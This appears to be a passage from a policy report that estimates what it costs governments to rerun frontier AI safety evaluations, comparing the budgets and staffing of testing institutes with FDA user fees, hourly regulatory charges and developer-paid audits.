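The law lets the office evaluate a model only on particular grounds, not routinely at each release. Three such investigations a year, each the size of scope B, would need an estimated five full-time people. The office could manage that now if the five had the right skills and the three cases did not arrive together. Applying scope B to 24 releases a year would take almost everyone in the safety unit, including people who aren't engineers or scientists.

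Every provider of a model with systemic risk has to assess and reduce large-scale dangers, and the rest of the Brussels unit would still have to read the results and decide whether they are good enough. A weak reading team might also miss the documents that justify a demand for access, which would make the testing team less useful.

### What an equipped American center would cost

IFP's cost model is the most detailed public estimate for a testing institute. It covers two versions of the US center. To build it, IFP talked to people at leading evaluation organizations and compared its staffing estimates with AISI's staffing. The limited version, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write basic standards. The equipped version, at $84 million, would do everything the administration asks of the center in its AI Action Plan.

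The model works mainly by counting people:

**total = (staff + 10% for other overheads) × (1 + 10% for contracts + 8% for computing)**

IFP gives the first four amounts in the table. The others are estimates, worked out backwards from the total and the percentages.

| Item | Cost of the equipped version |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
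| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Leadership and support staff | $12.7 million |
| Other overheads | $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants | $7.1 million |
| Computing | $5.7 million |
| **Total** | **$84.0 million** |

Running evaluations accounts for only about a sixth of IFP's $84 million. The rest pays for other work, so the total does not contradict the $21 million for scope B.

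The computing line is the weakest part of the budget. If the center spent all $5.7 million on scope B for 24 releases, it would have about $237,000 for each, slightly more than the middle estimate of $220,000. But the estimates for one release range from $63,000 to $759,000, and at the high end the year's tokens would cost $18 million. The $5.7 million also has to pay for trial runs of new tests, elicitation and tests of foreign models. METR's Hugging Face investigation alone would have used 7% of it.

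The limited version would have about $1.8 million for computing, or $73,000 for each of the 24 releases. That would cover the tokens only if agents finished most hacking tasks early.

In the middle estimate for scope B, computing costs 40% as much as the staff who run the tests, compared with 8% in IFP's model. The lower share may be reasonable for an institute where most people write standards or brief officials, but not for its testers. The right share is also rising because, by a rough estimate, the cost of testing a leading model doubles or triples each year, while salaries grow slowly. If the $5.3 million for a year of scope B grew at that rate for two years, it would reach $21 million to $48 million, or 30% to 67% of what the equipped center spends on staff and overheads.

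An institute that kept to 8% would have to cut token budgets and accept lower scores. AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

The staff estimates also depend on how long tests stay useful. In the equipped version, an estimated 70 people would develop evaluations and standards, and IFP expects some of them to move to other work, such as running evaluations, once they have built the first set. But if leading models outgrow the tests within months, these people will have to keep developing new ones, and the center will have to hire more people to run the tests or run fewer of them.

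Pay could also raise the total. IFP assumes the same salary for everyone, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. If 20 senior researchers cost $1 million each instead of $350,000, the center would need an estimated $13 million more a year. NIST has special authority to pay some scientists above the scale, but probably far less than $1 million.

Even so, $84 million looks like a reasonable estimate for an institute with such broad duties, at least for its first year. It's close to AISI's budget, but the match is weak confirmation because IFP used AISI as a guide to staffing.

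The center could also get money from sources other than Congress. IFP notes that about 70% of NIST's main research account is flexible, that the Commerce Department has a fund for one-off expenses, and that other agencies could pay the center for tests. But $84 million would be about 12% of the funding in the House's draft for all of NIST's laboratory programs, and their directors would presumably resist losing it.

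### Money, people and access

The next table compares the three institutes. The American staff number is the estimate from the center's budget. A year of scope B takes 38 people, and a full rerun of one release takes a team of 12.

| | AISI | US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical | About 22 (estimate) | 71 in two units |
| 38 people as a share of staff | Up to 38% | 170% | 54% |
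| Teams of 12 it could form at once | 8 | 1 | 3, from the safety unit |
| Legal right to a model | No | No | In some cases |

Judging by these numbers, the institutes may be far too small. The US center could not staff two full reruns at once, although five leading models shipped or returned within about two weeks in July 2026. Britain has enough staff for now, but its government has fixed AISI's main budget until 2030, and testing costs are rising fast. If the computing for scope B doubles each year, it will cost an estimated $42 million in 2029–30. If it triples each year, it will cost an estimated $143 million, more than AISI's entire budget even with the extra £120 million. These projections are not very reliable, since regulators would surely test fewer models or use smaller samples before paying that much, though doing so would weaken the checks.

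These sums can also be read as trivial for a state, in which case money can't be the main obstacle. AISI's £240 million is 0.4% of its department's research budget for the same four years. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81 billion in regular spending, and IFP's $84 million equipped center would take about 0.1% of that. IFP compares the center's cost to the price of one F-35A fighter jet.

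The sums are smaller still next to the companies' revenue. Christoph's estimate of Alphabet's maximum EU fine implies that the company takes in more than €300 billion a year, or about €34 million an hour. It takes in the cost of a year of scope B for all six developers in roughly half an hour, and the US center's yearly appropriation in about 15 minutes. This revenue shows what Alphabet could afford rather than what it spends on AI, since most of it comes from advertising and other businesses.

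Recent events mostly support the second reading for Britain. AISI had plenty of money in September 2026 and still did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its launch. The US center, with an eighth of AISI's budget, had tested two earlier Claude models before their release. A larger budget would not have helped AISI get the model and can do little to lengthen a three-day window.

For the United States, the first reading is at least partly right. A center with $10 million could not rerun the decisive tests on every leading model and still do its other work, even with the largest plausible savings. The president's request would leave it about $7 million a year for everything else after rerunning the tests, which is tight but possible. But more money alone would not restore the published reports or provide a permanent director, and an institute whose last two directors left within months would struggle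 to recruit 40 more specialists.

Money and staffing are also more closely linked than the two readings suggest. Paying 38 testers $1 million each would cost $38 million, less than half of AISI's present budget, but most civil service pay rules limit salaries to far less than $1 million. A government that relaxed those rules could probably fill much of the shortage by paying more. If it raised the budget but kept the rules, it would end up with unfilled posts, as the EU AI Office did in 2025.

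AISI can make good use of its additional £120 million without better access. Before a developer hands over a model, it can build private tasks, measure how long people take to complete them, pay for a laboratory trial and keep several teams ready. Scope C's new tasks and trial would cost $2.9 million to $6.2 million for each set, so one year's share of the new money, about $54 million, would pay for at least eight sets (estimate). AISI would run short of people qualified to write the tasks long before it spent the money.

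## Fee-funded review: FDA user fees and their use for AI

A government could pay for AI testing by charging the developers, as the United States charges drug companies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new medicine, gets about three quarters of its money for drug review from user fees, which it charges the companies whose drugs it reviews.

### How the drug fees work

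In the late 1980s, the FDA took a median of 29 months to review a new drug, and more than 70% of new medicines went on sale abroad first, according to *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* by BIO, the biotechnology trade group. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies would pay fees for the FDA to hire reviewers, and the FDA would commit to deadlines. Staff working on reviews grew from 1,277 in 1992 to 2,365 in 2002.

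The act runs for five years at a time. Before each renewal, the FDA and the drug industry negotiate a letter listing the deadlines and other goals the agency promises to meet, and Congress then writes the terms into law. American Action Forum's *Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement* explains that a five-year term gives enough time to plan hiring while still allowing the goals to be revised as science changes. The current version expires on September 30, 2027. The FDA published its draft letter for the next five years in August 2026, and Congress should receive the final one by January 15, 2027, according to the law firm Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*.

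Companies pay one fee when they apply to sell a drug and another every year for each approved product on the market. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page gives the rates for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

| Fee | Fiscal year 2026 | Fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Application with clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Application without clinical data | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
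| Yearly program fee for each product | $442,213 | $416,857 |

Each strength of a drug counts as a separate product with its own program fee, up to five fees for each approved application. A small company can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first application, and most drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee.

RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, puts base revenue for 2027 at about $1.5 billion before adjustments for inflation and other costs. By law, 20% of the revenue has to come from applications and 80% from program fees. The FDA therefore works out the application fee backwards from the amount it needs:

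**application fee = 20% of target revenue ÷ expected number of applications**

The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) sets a revenue target of $1.556 billion, with 20% to come from application fees. The agency expected about 66.5 full-fee applications, the average of the previous ten years, so it set the fee at $4.68 million. If it had expected only 45, as in 2022, the fee would have been an estimated $6.9 million for the same work.

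The 20/80 split between application fees and program fees limits how much income the FDA loses when few applications arrive. The number of full-fee applications has ranged from 45 to 82 a year over the past decade, while the roughly 2,800 program fees (estimate) change little from year to year. If 45 full-fee applications arrived when the FDA expected 66.5, it would lose about $100 million, or 6% of its fee income (estimate), compared with 32% if it relied on application fees alone.

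### What a review costs

The application fee doesn't show what a review costs. In its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, the FDA explains that it pools the money and that the charges are "not a fee for service".

Companies that develop certain drugs, such as treatments for tropical diseases, can earn a voucher for a fast review of another drug. They can use the voucher or sell it. Whoever uses it pays a fee equal to the extra cost of a fast review over a standard one, so the FDA has to estimate the cost of each.

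The FDA's *Fee Rate for Using a Priority Review Voucher in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) sets out the calculation. In fiscal year 2024 the agency spent $290.4 million reviewing 76 applications for novel drugs and biological products. It gave 42 of them a fast review, officially called a priority review, and the other 34 a standard one. The FDA assumes that a fast review takes 1.67 times as much effort. If *α* is the cost of a standard review:

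**(42 × 1.67 × α) + (34 × α) = $290.4 million**

**α = $2.79 million, and 1.67 × α = $4.66 million**

The total is reliable, but the split between the two kinds of review is partly a guess, because the FDA has never tracked the cost of fast reviews separately. It assumes that a fast review costs 1.67 times as much as a standard one, a ratio it got by dividing the ten months of a standard review by the six months of a fast one. Research cited by the FDA supports ratios from 1.48 to 2.35. Across that range, a standard review would cost an estimated $2.2 million to $3.0 million, and a fast one $4.5 million to $5.1 million.

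The averages also vary widely from year to year. The voucher fee for 2025 was 89% higher than the year before, mainly because the FDA had reviewed fewer applications at a higher total cost, according to Citeline's *US FDA's New Voucher Fee Reveals Standard, Priority Review Cost Spike*. Lachman Consultants' *Fee Rate Announced for Using a Priority Review Voucher in Fiscal Year* (2025) reports that the fee fell the next year from $2,482,446 to $1,962,472. The higher fee implies that a standard review cost about $3.6 million in fiscal year 2023 (estimate), compared with $2.79 million a year later. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that the FDA has since announced a voucher fee for fiscal year 2027, so the 2024 costs are no longer the newest.

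For novel drugs, the ten-month and six-month review periods start 60 days after the company applies, so companies wait about twelve or eight months in total. The FDA promises to meet its deadline for 90% of the six-month reviews.

The FDA's drug review program has far more staff than any AI testing institute. Fees and taxes together paid for 5,153 full-time positions in fiscal year 2025. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) reports the equivalent of 2,055 people doing direct review work at the agency's main drug center and puts the full cost of adding one more at $380,675. That is close to the $350,000 per employee used in the estimates for AI testing. At the FDA's cost per person, a standard review takes roughly 7 person-years and a fast one 12.

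The next table compares these reviews with scope B, the rerun of a model's decisive safety tests. The person-years and all the scope B figures are estimates.

| | FDA standard review | FDA fast review | Scope B for one AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.79 million | $4.66 million | $0.9 million |
| Staff time | 7 person-years | 12 person-years | 1.6 person-years |
| Duration | 10 months | 6 months | 4 to 9 weeks |
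| Repeats the company's tests | No | No | Yes |

A regulator that spent as much on each model release as the FDA spends on a drug would need an estimated $67 million to $112 million a year to cover 24 releases. IFP's $84 million American center falls within that range.

The 76 reviews accounted for 16% of the $1.77 billion that drug review cost in 2024. That year, the main drug center also oversaw about 10,000 active files on experimental drugs, handled requests for 4,028 meetings with companies, and processed 2,463 applications to change how a drug is made. An AI regulator would have similar work between releases, such as answering developers' questions and following up on incidents. A budget that covered only reruns would not pay for this work.

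### Why the FDA doesn't repeat trials

FDA reviewers examine a company's trial data in detail, often down to individual patients, and run their own statistical analyses. Inspectors visit factories and some of the hospitals that ran the trials. But the FDA does not repeat the trials. The equivalent for an AI model would be reanalyzing the developer's evaluation data and conducting inspections. The FDA's spending is therefore a guide to the cost of checking a company's evidence closely, not of reproducing it.

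Repeating a trial would cost much more than reviewing it. *Estimated Costs of Pivotal Trials for Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Moore et al., 2018) puts the median cost of a pivotal trial, the kind the FDA relies on to approve a drug, at $19 million. That is four to seven times the cost of an FDA review, and many drugs need two such trials. Repeating a trial could also take years. If the original had already shown that the drug works, it would be hard to justify giving half the new patients a placebo.

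The FDA relies on reanalysis rather than reproduction largely because trials are slow, expensive and involve patients. Most AI tests have none of these problems. A regulator can rerun a set of 78 hacking tasks in days, on an exact copy of the model, for an estimated $10,000 to $90,000 in tokens. All of scope B costs less than a third as much as a standard drug review. An AI regulator can therefore do both reanalysis and reproduction, and the FDA's practice is not an argument against reproducing AI tests.

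The exception is the uplift trial, which involves people and can cost as much as Active Site's $1.9 million. The FDA's approach fits such trials well. A regulator could check the records, inspect the laboratory and reanalyze the results, and save its money for a new trial that tests something different.

A regulator that can rerun tests cheaply might also neglect to read the developer's submission closely. Much of the value of a drug review comes from asking whether the trial measured the right thing in the right people, which can't be settled by rerunning it. The FDA tries to settle some of these questions early through special protocol assessment, which lets a company get the agency's agreement on a trial's design before the trial starts. An AI regulator could likewise agree with a developer on token budgets, scaffolds and scoring before testing begins. This would take a few meetings and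 remove many of the differences in set-up that make two scores hard to compare.

A bigger difference is that a company legally can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its deadline, while an AI developer can usually release a model before a regulator has finished reviewing it. Drug companies pay for faster reviews because they can't earn revenue from a new drug until it is approved. Without a similar requirement, AI developers would have little reason to want a well-staffed regulator, and might prefer one with too few staff to find many problems.

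### Fees, deadlines and independence

The usual objection to user fees is that a regulator will go easy on the companies that pay its staff. There is some evidence from the FDA's drug program, but most of it concerns the deadlines that came with the fees, and the effects of the fees and the deadlines are hard to separate.

The most discussed study is *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn. After the 1992 act, the FDA's approvals bunched in the weeks before its deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers published corrections but stood by their main conclusion. The comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which should have included many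 difficult applications. This weakens the alternative explanation that drugs approved near the deadline had more problems because difficult applications take longest to review.

Defenders of the program reply that slow reviews also kill people. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster approvals under the act had saved at least 140,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn was about 56,000 years of life lost. This is a good argument for the program as a whole, but it doesn't show that the FDA stayed independent. A regulator that had been much too slow could give in to pressure and still do more good than harm.

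For AI the balance is harder to judge. Patients may have no other treatment while they wait for a drug, but people who wait a month for a new model can keep using the old one. And if a dangerous model helps someone make a weapon, the victims may never have used the model.

Companies have more direct influence through the negotiations over renewal. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page, which logs the talks on the next five-year agreement, lists 57 sessions with industry and three with patients, consumer advocates and other outsiders between early November 2025 and early January 2026. The count slightly exaggerates the imbalance, because the industry talks were split among six groups, some of them on narrow technical matters. But in the group on the safety of drugs already on sale, companies discussed how much fee money should go to Sentinel, the system used to monitor their own products for harmful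 effects, and then made a counterproposal to the FDA's plans.

If Congress did not renew the act before it expired, the FDA would lose the right to collect the fees. BIO recalls that in past cycles, the agency prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers as the deadline approached. That pressure surely makes it hard for the FDA to walk away from the talks.

BIO says the fees "do not change any safety standards", and Akin points out that the act doesn't presuppose the outcome of any review. Both are right about the law. A company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug. But BIO represents companies that pay the fees, Akin was writing for clients, and neither addresses the pressure that renewal creates.

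Congress lets the FDA collect and spend user fees only if taxpayers also fund drug review, so fees can't replace public money entirely. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA had to spend at least $288 million of ordinary appropriations on drug review, and it spent $399 million. The required minimum is now less than a fifth of total spending on drug review.

Large fee income doesn't guarantee enough reviewers either. Companies have been paying the FDA for reviewers it doesn't have. The slides for the FDA's *Public Meeting on Financial Transparency and Efficiency* (2026) show the drug program's fee-funded payroll falling from $972 million in 2025 to an expected $910 million in 2026, while unspent fees were expected to grow from $414 million to $601 million. The agency did not expect to raise its revenue target for extra workload until it had "restaffed" its review functions.

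Political pressure for speed can also come from outside the fee system. The FDA awarded 22 vouchers under a separate pilot program that offered faster reviews for drugs that matched national priorities. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the agency has awarded none since the commissioner who championed the program left in May 2026, although the health department says the pilot continues. A deadline that Congress and the FDA agree on in public is more predictable than a fast track that depends on one official.

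### Charging by the hour

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges companies for the time its staff spend on their applications. In fiscal year 2024 the rate was $317 an hour. The commission also charges the owners of operating reactors a yearly fee, and by law it must recover most of its budget from the industry.

At that rate, the 72 person-weeks of scope B would cost a developer an estimated $913,000, assuming a 40-hour week, plus the cost of tokens. The regulator's own cost for the same staff is an estimated $548,000, but the nuclear rate also covers more of the commission's overheads.

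One clear advantage of hourly charges for AI testing is that the developer pays for any extra work its poor documentation causes, whereas under a flat fee the regulator pays for it. Matching a developer's set-up takes weeks if the developer supplies vague settings and incomplete logs, but very little time if it supplies a working copy.

When a regulator bills by the hour, companies can't predict the total, and a slow regulator earns more than a quick one. Small companies suffer most because they may have to pay for years of review before they sell anything. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to charge a lower hourly rate to companies applying to build advanced reactors. An AI regulator could limit the problem by quoting a maximum price in advance for each set of tests.

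### Fees for a handful of AI developers

If six developers split the center's annual cost of $84 million equally, each would owe $14 million a year. That is trivial for Alphabet but could be a serious obstacle for a young company with one good model.

The small number of payers is a bigger problem than the amount they would pay. One program fee supplies an estimated 0.03% of the FDA's fee income, while one AI developer would supply 17% of the center's. If a developer refused to pay, merged with a rival or stopped building leading models, the center would lose enough funding to employ about 40 people. The director would likely consider that loss before publishing a damaging report, even if the developer made no threat.

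The FDA aims to hold a reserve of 10 to 14 weeks of operating costs. Under the same rule, a center that costs $84 million a year would hold an estimated $16 million to $23 million. That would be just enough to cover the loss of one of its six payers for a year, but losing two would exhaust the reserve.

Keeping some public money in the budget would also help. If the center copied the FDA's mix, with about 77% from fees, developers would pay an estimated $65 million in total, or $10.8 million each. Taxpayers would pay an estimated $19 million, slightly less than the House bill would authorize.

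How to divide the bill is a separate choice. The estimates below assume that six developers together make 24 releases a year and that each fee design raises $84 million in a normal year. The last column shows what happens if releases unexpectedly fall by a third.

| Fee design | Developer with 1 release | With 4 releases | With 8 releases | Center's income with 16 releases instead of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
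| Equal yearly fee | $14.0 million | $14.0 million | $14.0 million | $84.0 million |
| Fee per release only | $3.5 million | $14.0 million | $28.0 million | $56.0 million |
| FDA's split, 20% per release and 80% yearly | $11.9 million | $14.0 million | $16.8 million | $78.4 million |

An equal fee gives the center the most stable income, but a company that releases one model a year pays as much as one that releases eight. A fee per release follows the workload more closely but creates worse incentives. A developer could save $3.5 million by calling a new model an update, and the regulator would lose money whenever it agreed that a minor update needed no test. The FDA's split makes both incentives much weaker because the fee for each release is only $700,000, which is also fairly close to the estimated $0.9 million cost of scope B.

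Fees could instead depend on the developer's size. The FDA's generic drug program charges large companies $1,927,291 a year, medium ones $770,916 and small ones $192,729, a ratio of 10 to 4 to 1. If three of the six developers counted as large, two as medium and one as small, each large developer would pay about $21.5 million, each medium one $8.6 million and the small one $2.2 million (estimates). The FDA also gives small makers of medical devices a 75% discount on most application fees. Size brackets are simple and address most of the worry about new companies, but they make the center more dependent on the largest developers, which would supply over three quarters of the fees in this example.

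A fee proportional to revenue concentrates the bill even more. If one developer belonged to a group with $400 billion in revenue and the other five had $40 billion each, the large group would pay an estimated $56 million and the others an estimated $5.6 million each. The large group could fairly object that most of its revenue has nothing to do with AI. But if the law counted only AI revenue, companies that build their models into search engines and office software would have a lot of freedom over how much to report.

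Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission already charges very large online platforms a similar fee for their supervision, capped at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income. Because the cap depends on profit, a company that reports a loss pays nothing, however much supervision it needs. The same rule would exempt any AI company that spends all its revenue on computing, and a developer would need $28 billion in net income before the cap allowed a fee of $14 million. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees in court, and in September 2025 the General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set its method through the wrong legal procedure. A government that wants AI fees should write the formula into the law itself.

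Any fee formula raises a question of fairness between countries. The American center also tests Chinese models, whose developers would be unlikely to pay. American companies would then be funding tests of their competitors' models. The FDA avoids this problem because a foreign company has to apply, and pay, before it can sell a drug in the United States. The agency treats a voucher application as incomplete until the company has paid every fee. No government can impose that condition on a model that anyone can download. It would probably be fairest to fund tests of foreign and freely downloadable models from taxes, and to charge developers only for tests of their own models.

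A five-year agreement would also be too rigid. The FDA raises its fee target each year for inflation, by about 5% in 2026, and can adjust it for workload. If the computing cost of testing a leading model doubles each year, it will be 16 times as high in the fifth year as in the first. An AI fee law could fix the formula for five years, but it would have to let the regulator update the computing part every year, perhaps by charging developers directly for the tokens. The developer could also supply the tokens free, which would cost it less than their list price and mean the regulator didn't have to budget for an expense it can't forecast.

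### Audits that developers pay for directly

Developers can also hire outside auditors themselves, and American policy is moving in that direction. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026.

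This is the cheapest arrangement for the government. It needs no fee law or budget, and private firms can pay specialists more than the civil service can. It can also start quickly. The White House's deadline came less than four weeks after the announcement.

Because of this haste, the auditors will start work before they know what to measure the companies against. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the companies have to hire their auditors. An audit of internal controls also isn't a reproduction of a company's evaluations, since an auditor can confirm that the company has a testing procedure and follows it without rerunning any tests. A yearly audit also covers many releases at once, so several later releases could already be on sale by the time an auditor reported on the first.

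The conflict of interest is also more direct when developers choose their own auditors than it is with user fees. A drug company can't choose its FDA reviewer or take its fee elsewhere after a rejection, but a developer can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, and auditors know that being strict could lose them the work. Evaluators who work inside developers by agreement face a milder version of this problem.

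An experiment in India suggests how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied industrial plants in Gujarat that had to pay for yearly pollution audits. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. For some of the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Other inspectors then repeated a sample of the measurements. These randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

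The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Auditing AI also involves more judgment than measuring smoke from a chimney. But every part of the reform would work for AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, a government center could assign the auditors, and the center could rerun a random sample of the test results the auditors accepted.

The last part, spot-checking, is cheap enough to start with. Checking 24 releases would cost an estimated $1.6 million to $4.2 million a year, which the American center could pay from its current $10 million without charging fees. The auditors would do most of the work at the developers' expense, knowing that someone might repeat any of it.
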